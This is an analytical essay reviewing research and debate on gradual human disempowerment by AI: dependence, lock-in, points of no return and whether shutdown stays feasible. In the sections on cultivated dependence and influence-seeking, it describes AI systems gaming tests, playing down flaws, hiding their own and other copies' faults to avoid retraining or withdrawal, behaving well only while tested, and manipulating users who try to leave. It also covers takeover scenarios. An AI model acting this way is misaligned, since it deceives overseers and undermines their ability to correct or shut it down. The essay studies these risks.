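Kulveit and colleagues expect economic and cultural pressure to make such a cut harder. AI companies could spend part of their profits on lobbying and advertising against it, much as the tobacco industry influenced policy and public attitudes for decades. According to the paper, companies that invest heavily in advanced AI already own most of the largest social media sites. Voters might not want to give up AI companions or tutors. The officials who drafted the plan might themselves rely on AI for advice about which laws to pass and how to write them.

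Fixing one of these problems can also worsen another. The basic income protects households from losing wages, but makes them dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Restricting AI propaganda would give ministers power over what citizens can read. More direct democracy would give voters more power over ministers, but also give more power to whatever shaped the voters' opinions.

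One of the paper's remedies, progressive taxation of AI revenues, could put a government in this position, depending on how it spends the money. Cash payments would leave households dependent on AI profits, but subsidies for human work, which the paper also suggests, would keep nurses employed and preserve the fallback. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* urges passing such taxes early, while governments still have an incentive to look after their citizens.

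A government could also save some of its AI revenue, or cut AI use over ten years instead of one. It might accept being poorer, which would be easier if AI had first made the country very rich.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) builds a larger argument on the comparison with oil states. Its title adapts "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to do worse for ordinary citizens than countries with more varied economies. It argues that if AI replaces people as the main source of production, powerful companies and governments gain less by investing in people. Its proposed remedies include AI that assists workers instead of replacing them, more democratic institutions, and safety technology that doesn't require central control. Workers who use AI as an assistant would probably be better able to carry on without it. But an economy-wide halt would be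 harder to enforce if many different owners controlled the AI.

In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), Drago discusses tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers never write down, as a barrier to automation. Such knowledge may delay the replacement of an experienced nurse, but it would also be among the hardest things to recover after she left.

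### Where the argument bears on shutdown

Kulveit and colleagues hardly discuss switching AI off. In reviewing earlier work, they quote Critch and Stuart Russell on a future in which people could not agree "when and how much to slow down or shut down" technological progress, but they do not propose a shutdown plan themselves. They recommend measuring human influence, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and making democratic processes faster and more representative.

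"Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that limits on AI will serve "mostly as stopgaps", because the more a limit costs, the more firms gain by evading it, and countries that adopt limits may fall behind those that don't. For the longer term, it proposes research into ecosystem alignment, which means keeping a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems responsive to human values. According to the paper, nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. It is "currently possible to intervene", the paper argues, but the loss of human influence could later become effectively irreversible. The paper doesn't say when, and lists the thresholds among the questions for future research.

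The link to shutdown therefore has to be inferred. Anticipatory disinvestment and dependence on AI taxes would both make withdrawing AI more disruptive. Most of the argument, though, is about who can influence the government. Citizens who pay little tax and no longer staff the army or the hospitals can't put much pressure on a government, so a shutdown they wanted might not happen even if it would cause little disruption. Conversely, a country could depend on AI for its food and electricity while its citizens kept full control of the government and repeatedly voted to leave the AI running. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise hold that dependence doesn't necessarily produce disempowerment, and that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of regaining their influence.

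### Whether judgement declines before or after delegation

To decide to shut an AI down, people also need to be able to recognise that something has gone wrong. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that this ability declines after institutions delegate decisions to AI. Institutions that concentrate on visible crises come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, and remove it. Analysts who could have spotted long-term dangers leave or spend their time on emergencies, until nobody has the expertise to challenge the AI. In Sahoo's simulation, the loss of human capacity becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if governments give people ways to contest decisions and reserve some attention for high-impact problems. These timelines follow from the simulation's assumptions and have no independent support.

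*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the decline began before AI. It disputes the claim that institutions already serve people fairly well, and it criticises Sahoo for assuming a healthy starting point. Its evidence comes from the United States, where the share of adults at the lowest literacy levels rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, and most of that period came before chatbots were in wide use. It also cites a study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page of 1,779 policy issues between 1981 and 2002, which found that ordinary citizens generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests.

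Neither finding measures how well people judge whether to hand a decision to AI, and the essay calls itself a synthesis open to correction. Gilens and Page's result also shows that some people hold power over others, which is different from everyone losing it. If the essay is right, however, limiting the use of AI would not ensure that a government could recognise a good reason for a shutdown. The government would also have to repair schools, news media and legislatures that were already failing.

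### Attempts to formalise and measure it

Work from 2026 examines parts of the argument but does not test its central prediction. In June, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) called for a formal framework to define gradual disempowerment clearly, even for military AI alone. It warned that people might not notice small losses of control until they had given up their authority. In August, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) mathematically modeled one small part of the process, a person becoming dependent on an AI adviser.

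*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in people's conversations with chatbots. An interaction can count as disempowering if it leaves someone with a distorted view of reality or value judgements that are not authentically their own. Deferring to the AI does not count by itself. The paper connects this to the larger argument by suggesting that people will compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but AI distorts their human members' values, important work could drift away from what people want even though people still do part of it. Chat records could reveal the distortion, but showing that these teams win would take evidence from workplaces and markets.

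### Who would lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes by a critic who likes much of the paper, disputes the claim that people would lose control because they lost their wages. If AI does the work and earns no wages, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people. The critic accepts that most people might lose influence, but doubts that the few dozen who run the leading countries and AI companies would, because they could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen and coordinate to prevent it. The critic guesses that everyone losing power even though the technical problem of alignment has been solved is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

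In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of its authors replied to a similar objection that shareholders may have very little sense of what their companies are doing, and expected existing safeguards to fail first on the question of AI rights. The objector replied that shareholders still receive the profits, and asked for one concrete story in which every step is plausible and no human ends up in charge. The paper does cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs, but in that case power passed to other humans.

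Even if the critic is right about who keeps power, a shutdown could still be unlikely. A few owners and officials could order one, but they would also lose the most from it, and everyone else would have few ways to make them do it.

### Whether people would notice and resist

The critic also expects a gradual process to give people time to understand the danger and powerful AI to help them respond. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's post *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls the problem "exactly the sort of thing which corrigibility would solve". Corrigible AI, roughly, accepts correction, including being switched off, although the commenter notes that researchers use the word in different senses. In the narrow sense, corrigibility preserves the technical ability to stop a system, but a hospital manager may still have no reason to stop it, and the hospital may still lack the trained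 nurses to replace it.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion suggests a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which AI that satisfies the preferences of unwise people will not make them wise. If someone would rather not question a cherished belief, their AI could respect that wish even if this led to disaster. An AI that made people wiser against their immediate wishes might prevent the disaster, but it would then be steering them. Another participant replies that people who do listen to AI advice would keep their influence, so humanity would suffer a one-time loss, not a continuing one. If only 1% listened, that loss could still reduce human control over the future a hundredfold.

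Mowshowitz expects competition to overwhelm such caution, because people who cede more control to AI will beat those who cede less. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disagrees, arguing that an owner could let AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits. That owner would remain rich but might not know how to run the business without the AI.

The critic also offers a stronger version of the paper's argument. In this scenario, about 20 companies build advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers, who increasingly prefer systems that flatter them and play down future risks. People adopt beliefs that justify these choices, such as that AI is entitled to pursue its own aims. Truthful systems remain available, but most people treat their warnings as an attack. Someone could publish excellent evidence for a shutdown and have it dismissed.

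In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the gradual disempowerment argument assumes each change accelerates the next without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict and organised resistance, partly because people act on what they think is coming. Just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money, the expectation of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls this a social singularity. An early backlash might lead governments to act while hospitals still had enough staff to manage without AI. But he also lists attachment and lock-in among the social forces involved, and these could have the opposite effect.

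Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that AI could help a state predict unrest and suppress it before it became effective. This argument answers Jedlička only for the later stages, after the state has automated much of its security apparatus.

### Whether handing over control would be bad

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether giving up control is necessarily a loss. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI might make better decisions for them. In that case, refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a state run largely by AI might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. They worry that citizens could lose the means to insist on those benefits if the state's incentives changed.

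Sienicki and Sienicki allow for a handover that can be revised. The hospital could let AI make every triage decision and still reverse course, as long as it kept employing nurses who could do triage.

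## Whether dependence can lock in without misaligned AI

Lock-in is a state of affairs that persists because leaving it has become impractical or impossible. People could be locked in to using AI, which would make a shutdown infeasible, or locked in to AI with a serious fault. For example, a hospital that no longer employs nurses able to do triage may be unable to give up its triage software but still able to get it repaired. Being unable to give up AI is much less alarming if people can fix its faults while it runs.

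AI can also be faulty without being hostile. A triage system might optimize for a poor measure, such as recorded waiting times, but not resist when somebody changes the measure, whereas a power-seeking system would try to prevent the change. Few people in this debate doubt that a capable power-seeking system could entrench itself, so they mostly argue about AI that doesn't resist.

### Five mechanisms

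In Christiano's measurement scenario, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to score, and the results drift away from what people want. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) tries to explain why nobody would correct this in time. It assumes that AI already runs a very large part of the economy and that developers still can't give AI systems goals that are hard to measure.

| Mechanism | How it keeps a flawed system in use | Precedents that Clarke gives |
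|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | Anyone who gives the system up alone falls behind | Climate change, agriculture, New Zealand |
| Regulatory capture | People who profit from the system lobby against limits on it | Climate change |
| Genuine ambiguity | The measures look good, so people disagree about whether anything is wrong | Climate change, New Zealand |
| Dependency and deskilling | Society can't function without the system, and people stop learning the skills to replace it | Agriculture |
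| Opposition by the AI | The system hides problems or works against attempts to change it | New Zealand, with British settlers in the place of AI |

Short-term incentives could keep a police chief using crime-prediction software even after she realises that it is biased against people of colour. If she drops it, reported crime will probably rise and her career will suffer. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who commented on the post, wasn't sure that keeping such software is always a mistake, since the alternative might be more crime and biased officers. Clarke accepted this, but added that each decision to keep an algorithm could entrench it or set a precedent for others.

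To illustrate dependency, Clarke asks what would happen if researchers found that using electricity would eventually make the future worse. He expects people would look for ways to modify the network and try to discredit the research, but would not give up electricity. Giving it up would at least destabilise society and make conflict more likely. Giving up AI would face a further obstacle, because a country whose doctors and lawyers were mostly AI would probably have closed its medical and law schools to save money.

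In his summary, Clarke argues that competition, lobbying and ambiguity make people more dependent on AI, and that two other factors make the situation permanent: dependency combined with deskilling, and opposition by the AI. He is less sure about dependency when he discusses opposition, where he allows that the other factors might only delay a correction and make it harder, since people could eventually accept some disruption and relearn the skills. He relies on the AI's opposition to explain why they would still fail.

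Shah thinks that if lock-in happens, it will be mainly through dependency and opposition, with the other mechanisms relevant but less important. He may not think lock-in is likely. In an earlier comment on *What failure looks like*, he somewhat expected people to solve the measurement problem by default, because more capable AI could also improve human reasoning.

### Farming, muskets and vinegar

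Agriculture is the only precedent for which Clarke lists dependency as a cause. Farming communities could support more people than hunter-gatherer communities, and their numbers allowed them to displace their neighbours. After some generations, a farming community that wanted to return to foraging would have had too many people to feed and too few skilled hunters. Farmers may have been worse off than foragers for thousands of years, with more epidemics, harder physical work and a poorer diet, though Clarke notes that the evidence from ancient remains is disputed.

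Crops have no aims, so farming suggests that dependence and competition between people can keep a technology in place for a very long time. It is weaker evidence that faults in the technology would persist, because farmers could change their crops, tools and methods without giving up farming, and eventually they did. But the improvements came too late for most of the people who needed them.

The Māori were New Zealand's only inhabitants in 1769, but by 1872 the British had much of the influence over the country's future. Clarke attributes part of this change to the trade in muskets. Each tribe gained by buying guns, because tribes without them were helpless in the Musket Wars. Contact with the British also made many Māori richer at first. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. In 1848, the British bought over 30% of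 the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money.

Shah thought this example fitted AI surprisingly well, but it is a poor test of whether dependence alone is enough. The settlers' aims conflicted with those of the Māori. Once established, they broke agreements about how they would use the land, confiscated more of it under an 1863 law, and fought a series of wars. They correspond to AI that seeks power. If the British had only wanted to sell muskets, the Māori might have come to depend on foreign suppliers and still kept their country.

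Climate change is also weak evidence about dependence, because the damage persists for physical reasons even if people stop burning fossil fuels. Clarke calls his historical evidence far from decisive, and suggests looking for cases in which the same mechanisms were present but did not lead to lock-in. Without such cases, nobody can tell how often these mechanisms lead to lock-in.

*Critiquing “What failure looks like”* gives a small example of people abandoning a bad measure. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, which efficiently finds the best solution to a large class of problems. He later used it to plan his own diet, and told his wife to serve whatever the computer recommended. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 stock cubes a day. After several more attempts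 he settled on a common-sense diet. Dantzig could see what was wrong with the plans before he ate anything, and he already knew how to choose his meals without a computer.

Faults in police statistics are harder to see. American police departments use CompStat to track crime and help decide promotions. According to Clarke, reported crime in New York was down 80% one year, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was only about 40%. The manipulation came to light partly because people who knew about it could talk, and there might be no such people if software learned to manipulate the same figures.

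### Repairing AI without giving it up

One admirer of Clarke's post objects that it explains how AI could become locked in, but not how misaligned AI could. On this view, the economy's dependence on AI is not a long-term problem as long as people can find and fix the AI's faults. Something other than dependence would have to prevent those fixes, and the objector thinks only power-seeking AI could do so permanently.

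The objector applies this argument to each mechanism. Competitive pressure and honest disagreement already exist, and without power-seeking AI there is no obvious reason for them to become much worse over hundreds of years. Regulatory capture could leave companies with bad values in charge forever, but then the problem would be the companies, and making AI do what its developers intend would not solve it. Opposition by the AI plainly involves power-seeking. Dependency makes AI hard to remove, but it doesn't stop people from improving it.

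For example, a society that decided social media was harmful overall would find it extremely hard to ban, but modifying a service that people already use is much easier. YouTube kept its site running while it changed its recommendation software from maximising clicks to learning from human feedback. Christiano has taken a similar position on his own scenario. A comment under *What failure looks like* quotes him as saying that "misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem is locked in".

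This is a strong objection to the claim that dependence alone would be permanent. It is less reassuring about shutdown, because society might still be unable to do without AI. If a hospital's software ranks elderly patients too low, the supplier can retrain it and replace the old version overnight. But if criminals have taken control of the software, or nobody can work out why it makes a dangerous error, the hospital may have to switch it off before repairing it. A country could reopen all its medical schools over several centuries, but a hospital that discovers a danger this month can't wait ten years for new doctors to train.

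### Whether better AI would fix the rest

Carl Shulman, who also commented under *What failure looks like*, calls intermediate scenarios, such as a world of mediocre but indispensable AI, "unstable". He expects people with fairly well-aligned AI to immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as social media software that manipulates users for clicks. If people could no longer undo such harms, he thinks they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. Shulman can imagine a lasting world in which AI has taken over some countries and people still control others, but he expects people either to keep control or to lose nearly all of it.

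If Shulman is right, dependence matters less, because much of it takes years to build. Most experienced nurses, for example, don't retire or forget their work within a year. In the same discussion, Christiano accepted that an AI takeover might follow within perhaps a year of things going wrong. Gradual skill loss would then have little time to make a difference, although people could still depend heavily on AI for work they had never learned to do.

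Another commenter, SoerenMind, replied to Shulman that AI with slightly wrong aims might also aim at the wrong thing when people ask it to improve alignment. People could avoid this by checking its solutions, but if they could do that for such a hard problem, they could probably have supervised the AI without much difficulty.

The best answer to both Shulman and the power-seeking objection is that repair takes more than capable AI. Someone with authority over the system has to want it repaired, and someone has to understand it well enough to tell whether the repair worked. YouTube owned its software and employed the engineers who understood it, but a hospital might do neither, and its supplier might profit from the fault. Clarke reports that Facebook spent $17 million on lobbying in 2019 while regulators were trying to restrict it. A company could lobby against a repair just as it could against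 a shutdown. Ministers could also conclude from good official figures that nothing needs repairing, and deskilling would leave fewer people able to recognise a bad triage decision without the software.

Researchers disagree about how well people would understand these systems. Shah argues that a neural network is easier to inspect than a human brain, so replacing individual workers with AI needn't make an organisation harder to understand. Another commenter, Ofer, objects that it is easier to find out why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, because people can question the editor and her colleagues. Clarke adds that an organisation designed for AI workers might look nothing like one designed for people, which would make it harder for outsiders to understand.

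A system can also hide its faults without any long-term plan to gain power. Clarke imagines police software whose only goal is to minimise complaints by the end of the day. It would have no reason to run a long campaign against reform, but it might offer better protection to people who don't complain. Anyone looking at the complaint figures would think that policing had improved. Others similarly argue that training AI on human approval can directly reward deception, even in a system that makes no plans beyond its current task.

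Dependence could plausibly keep flawed AI in use for decades even if the AI never sought power. This reliance would be permanent only if something kept people from relearning the lost skills or replacing the system after they agreed that they needed to. A government that benefited from the flaw might prevent both for a long time. But even a ten-year delay would be long enough to prevent an emergency shutdown.

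### Dependence that nobody intends

The right remedy depends on whether anyone is making the AI indispensable on purpose. Farming communities came to depend on agriculture without anyone planning to trap their descendants. The hospital could lose its trained nurses in the same way, through a series of sensible decisions by people who never misled anyone.

Use of the software would rise while training budgets and the number of qualified staff fell. Managers would not object to a fallback if somebody else paid for it, so public money for training and practice could solve much of the problem. Where competition is the obstacle, requiring every hospital to maintain a fallback would keep the careful ones from falling behind.

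Clarke also recommends building institutions that would respond well to warning shots, which are harmful but survivable incidents that reveal a larger danger. A clear account of the risk, published in advance, could describe what early incidents would look like. He is unsure whether faster AI progress would help. If change is slow, people may ignore the warnings, as they did with climate change, but if it is very fast, the first incident could be the catastrophe.

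### Dependence that a company cultivates

A company can also deliberately make its AI hard for customers to give up. Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, show part of how this might work. Their makers earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they benefit when people keep talking.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had the language model GPT-4o play the user in six popular apps, where it exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said farewell. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companions used one of six manipulative tactics. Some tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, while others aroused curiosity, for instance by asking whether the user wanted to see a selfie.

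In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues with 3,300 American adults, messages like these increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made them more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive. A company that used the tactics crudely could therefore lose customers.

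These results show that companion apps often try to prolong use, but are much weaker evidence of dependence. Someone who sends a few extra messages after saying goodbye might not be harmed if the app closed, and De Freitas and colleagues note that many companion apps lose users at a high rate over the long run. People's protests when companies retire a favourite model may be better evidence of attachment, but they don't show who encouraged it. The audit doesn't establish that anyone at the companies chose these tactics either. A model trained to keep people talking could learn them without instructions from an employee or any long-term aims of its own.

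A hospital's supplier would probably use other methods. It might store patient records in a format that no rival can read, charge heavily for exporting them, or offer a discount to hospitals that cancel their standby contracts. Leaving would become harder without the service improving. The hospital may resent this but be unable to leave, so the backlash that limits a companion app might not restrain the supplier. Rules could require open formats, free exports and a tested handover to a competitor. Consumer protection law could prohibit companion apps from manipulating users who try to leave. More training for nurses would also reduce the hospital's dependence, but the supplier could still keep making it harder to leave.

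### Dependence that an AI cultivates

The idea that an AI system might deliberately make itself indispensable rests mostly on theory. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes systems motivated to perform well in training and evaluations, whether or not their work is useful. Current models show similar behaviour when they write code that passes a test without solving the problem, or play down flaws in their work. This is evidence of misalignment, but not of an attempt to make people dependent.

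A closer match is what Redwood Research calls a deployment influence-seeker, an AI system that wants to be the one doing the work after its developers release it. Such a system might conceal its own faults and those of other copies, because discovery could lead developers to retrain or withdraw the whole model. Redwood Research describes its analysis as speculative and considers it unclear whether this aim is ambitious enough to motivate disempowering humanity. The aim could still give a system a reason to discourage alternatives to itself.

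Rules about exporting data would not remove that reason. The developer would need to retrain or replace the model, and the hospital would need a fallback that the model had not designed or tested. Trained nurses or a supplier whose AI ran on a different model could provide one.

### Telling influence-seeking from good service

The influence-seeking systems Christiano describes behave well at first because good service gets them more work. At that stage, they would therefore be hard to distinguish from systems that don't seek influence.

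At the hospital, an influence-seeking system might respond quickly, learn how each ward prefers to work, take over paperwork that nurses dislike, and offer to replace the old scheduling software. An excellent system with no interest in influence might do all of this too. The hospital could not tell the two apart by looking at satisfaction surveys, patient outcomes or a rapid rise in use.

An aligned AI and a fitness-seeking one might behave differently when doing a task well would make them easier to replace. A hospital could test for this by asking its system to write instructions for running triage without it, compare itself with a rival, or list its recent mistakes. Nurses would then try out the instructions and check the claims. Some checks should cover work that the system has little reason to expect anyone to examine, because Redwood Research expects fitness-seeking AI to do well only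 where somebody might check.

A poor result could have an innocent explanation. Redwood Research points out that AI may do badly on work that is hard to check because training gave it too little useful feedback. The hospital could test for this by asking the same system to write instructions for replacing a rival's product. If those were excellent and the instructions for replacing itself were repeatedly poor, influence-seeking would become a more plausible explanation, though the difference might still come from training data that contained more about the rival.

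A good result would not be conclusive either, since a capable system that recognised the test could behave well until it ended. Redwood Research expects developers to notice most fitness-seeking systems early, because such systems focus on the current task and have little reason to wait. This is least true of the deployment influence-seeker, which has to avoid looking dangerous to stay in use. The hospital can prepare without knowing which kind of system it has. It could schedule days when nurses run triage with the software off, following instructions they wrote themselves. If the nurses can't cope, it could hire or train more people.

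## Defining a point of no return

A point of no return is when it becomes too late to change course. A country that needs ten years to train new doctors can still give up its medical AI, provided that no disaster arrives in the meantime. Writers differ on when it becomes too late because they have different people and different ways of changing course in mind.

### Losing influence before losing control

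Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, defines the point of no return as "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". He was thinking partly about careers, since someone who plans to spend years in graduate school before working on AI safety needs to know when that work would stop being useful. That day could come long before any AI system holds political power.

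Kokotajlo gives three examples, none of which requires a visible catastrophe. In one, developers still have a superhuman AI confined, but nobody knows how to align it and rivals will soon release their own. In another, AI is good at little except persuasion, yet it has made politics so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously. In the third, which is closest to dependence, weak, narrow AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition defeats every attempt to slow development or keep AI out of positions of power. He later specified that he meant "AI-induced" points of no return, since a nuclear war or pandemic could also end people's influence over the future.

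A commenter under *The date of AI Takeover* objected that a point of no return makes sense only relative to a set of possible interventions. The last moment a net can catch a falling ball depends on the strength of the net. Kokotajlo agreed, and pointed out that his definition already refers to a particular "we". A hospital director may be unable to give up AI triage once her last trained triage nurse leaves, while a health minister who can send nurses from elsewhere still has time to do so.

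The commenter also doubted that anyone could date the loss, because influence declines gradually and a pessimist should think that most of it is already gone. Kokotajlo answered that he measures the loss against the influence people have now, so the point of no return comes when most of what remains is gone.

A point of no return for shutdown can mean that people have become unable to stop AI, or only that they have become unwilling. *AI timelines and points of no return*, an essay discussed on LessWrong, calls these the hard and soft points of no return. After the hard point, AI systems can prevent people from switching them off. After the soft point, people could still switch them off, but "there is not enough geopolitical will left to do so". The author expects the soft point to come first and thinks it would be about as difficult to recover from.

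In the discussion under *AI timelines and points of no return*, a commenter asks how political will can have a point of no return when it fluctuates so much. Mass unemployment might bring an anti-AI government to power, or a Chinese leader might decide that superintelligence has to be stopped and threaten nuclear war to force negotiations. The commenter doesn't consider these possibilities pleasant or sure to work. The author replies that AI interests could capture governments so thoroughly that they lose any independent will to govern. This makes the soft point more coherent but hard to identify, because a permanent loss of political will looks the same as a temporary one. Another participant would place the real point of no return at the moment when even the most powerful people can no longer detect a misaligned AI system or respond to it.

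### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in 1980 why people might miss the easiest time to act. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes his best-known formulation, which begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. For example, a hospital could drop its triage software in an afternoon during the first month, but it would have no record of the software's mistakes. Ten years later, it would have that record but no longer have the nurses to do triage without the software.

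*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that the benefits of a new technology tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms are often delayed and spread across everyone. The people who profit from the technology are therefore organised to defend it before the people it harms know they are affected.

The article also finds that the dilemma is less severe in practice than in its starkest form. Industrial countries put millions of polluting cars on the road and later cleaned them up. Nuclear power and civil aviation have good safety records, partly because competent organisations run a limited number of facilities or use highly standardised designs. Fixing a problem late works only if the harm doesn't suddenly become irreversible first. The article considers risks harder to manage when they depend on how society responds to a technology, or when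 the technology's capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined. Reliance on AI seems to have both features. Training the most powerful models looks more like nuclear power, since it requires large facilities that few organisations can build.

Collingridge also proposed remedies, though Genus and Stirling argue in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people who cite the dilemma often neglect them. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, manage entrenchment, and prefer systems made of many small units to those made of a few large ones. He also wanted decisions to be corrigible, meaning that people could discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. (AI researchers usually apply the word to the AI system itself.) For example, a hospital's decision to use AI software is fairly corrigible if the contract lasts one year and staff hold regular drills without the software.

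### When a shutdown is worth ordering

A simple rule shows how the practical kind of point of no return works. Let p be the chance, as decision-makers see it, of a loss that a shutdown would prevent. Let L be the size of that loss and W the withdrawal cost. A shutdown is worth ordering when

p × L > W,

so p has to be greater than W divided by L. In the table, L is always 10,000. All the figures are invented.

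| Situation | W | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Few people depend on the AI | 200 | 2% |
| Many depend on it, with nothing prepared | 3,000 | 30% |
| Many depend on it, but preparation has halved W | 1,500 | 15% |

Suppose officials put p at 5%. At first they should order the shutdown, because the expected loss of 500 from leaving the AI running exceeds W, which is 200. Once W reaches 3,000, they should leave the AI running, even though it is as dangerous as before. Preparation alone wouldn't change their decision, because 5% is still below the 15% threshold for a prepared shutdown. Then an incident convinces them that p is 40%. The expected loss is now 4,000, so they should order the shutdown even without preparation, although preparation would halve W.

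A practical window can therefore close and reopen. It closes for good only if W stays so high that no evidence available in time could raise p far enough. That could happen well before W equals L. If the danger is so hard to demonstrate that p will never exceed 20%, a W that stays at 3,000 is enough to close the window for good. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity eventually falls below a level from which it doesn't recover, and a loss like that would keep W high.

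An opportunity to shut AI down may also be too brief to use. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an advocacy post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's Fable 5 model "cracked open a brief window of attention" among policymakers, though it says they are still worried about the wrong risks. Its author runs a think tank that does this sort of advocacy and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly. Even if the claim is right, three months of attention, for example, won't help a government that needs a year to prepare a shutdown.

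The rule leaves out who bears the losses. A minister who orders a shutdown has to answer for the disruption immediately and gets little credit for a disaster that never happens, while much of L may fall on foreigners or future generations. If she counts only a tenth of L, she will act at a W of 200 only if p reaches 20%. At a W of 3,000, she would not act even if the disaster were certain.

A shutdown may also prevent only part of the danger. If rivals carry on and half the loss would happen anyway, L shrinks to 5,000 and the threshold rises from 30% to 60%. Repairing the AI, or waiting a month for better evidence, might do less damage than either shutting it down or leaving it alone. But because the chance of disaster in any one month is small, waiting can look sensible every month, and W may grow the whole time. The rule is also little help when the possible loss is human extinction. Treating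 that loss as infinite would justify a shutdown on the slightest suspicion, however much damage the shutdown did, and few governments would accept that.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) asks whether governments that decided to restrain AI development could still do so. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which already favours restraint. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier report concludes that the only course without an unacceptable risk of catastrophe is to build an "off switch" for AI development and then probably use it.

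The restraint Barnett describes mainly limits AI training. States would ban training runs above a set amount of computing and gather all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips from the factory, restrict research that undermined the limit, and verify that rival states did the same.

A freeze on training would leave existing models running, so a hospital would lose none of its current services. The losses would mostly be missed improvements and wasted investment. If freezing training cost 200 in the example and switching everything off cost 3,000, officials could justify the freeze at a p of 2%, provided that the danger came from models not yet trained.

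Barnett's plan relies on that condition. He calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly or substantially help people build another model that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. He assumes that no existing model qualifies. If one did, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which is much harder because a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Deleting the dangerous model would not reassure a rival state, because training leaves copies on many chips and nobody can reliably prove that every copy is gone.

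Barnett identifies fifteen pathways by which governments could lose the option of restraint. He sorts them into four groups and rates how reversible each one is.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Limits on training | More efficient algorithms; new methods, including more computing when a model runs | Training spread across many small sites; failure of research restrictions | |
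| Dangerous models | Creating one; releasing one; releasing one that operates autonomously | | |
| Political feasibility | | Dependence and public support; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of international verification; weak enforcement |

A limit on computing works only while dangerous models need a lot of it. More efficient training methods reduce that need, and governments can't make researchers forget those methods. Barnett cites estimates that the computing required for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the number of chips falls in proportion, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 41 after five years at the slowest rate, or about three after two years at the fastest.

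Barnett puts dependence in the political group. He expects the most noticeable downsides of restraint to grow as AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, though he thinks the risks of continued development would probably outweigh them. Investors will have bet on further progress, and people may like their AI companions or hope for medical breakthroughs. Job losses and misuse could turn the public against AI. In his scheme, dependence and company influence worsen each other.

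The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, but the gap between the ratings for dependence and dangerous models is plausible. Training people can lower W over several years, and an incident can raise p overnight, but neither will recover the weights of a model that strangers have copied. A practical point of no return can also lead to a physical one, for example if dependence keeps governments from acting for five years and a company creates a dangerous model in the fourth.

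Dependence could also undermine the plan to restrict only training. Barnett suggests that if states didn't trust the monitoring, they might, as a last resort, switch off their chips and let rival inspectors confirm it. That would stop inference too, so the disruption would be closer to that of a full shutdown.

### Whether to act early

Barnett finds no clear points of no return along these pathways. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows what a model can do until someone trains it. Researchers also can't reliably measure whether a system could set off dangerous AI development by itself. Dependence could be measured by, for example, the number of staff who can still work without AI, but there is no agreed danger level. Governments might recognise a threshold only after crossing it, so Barnett advises them to act now.

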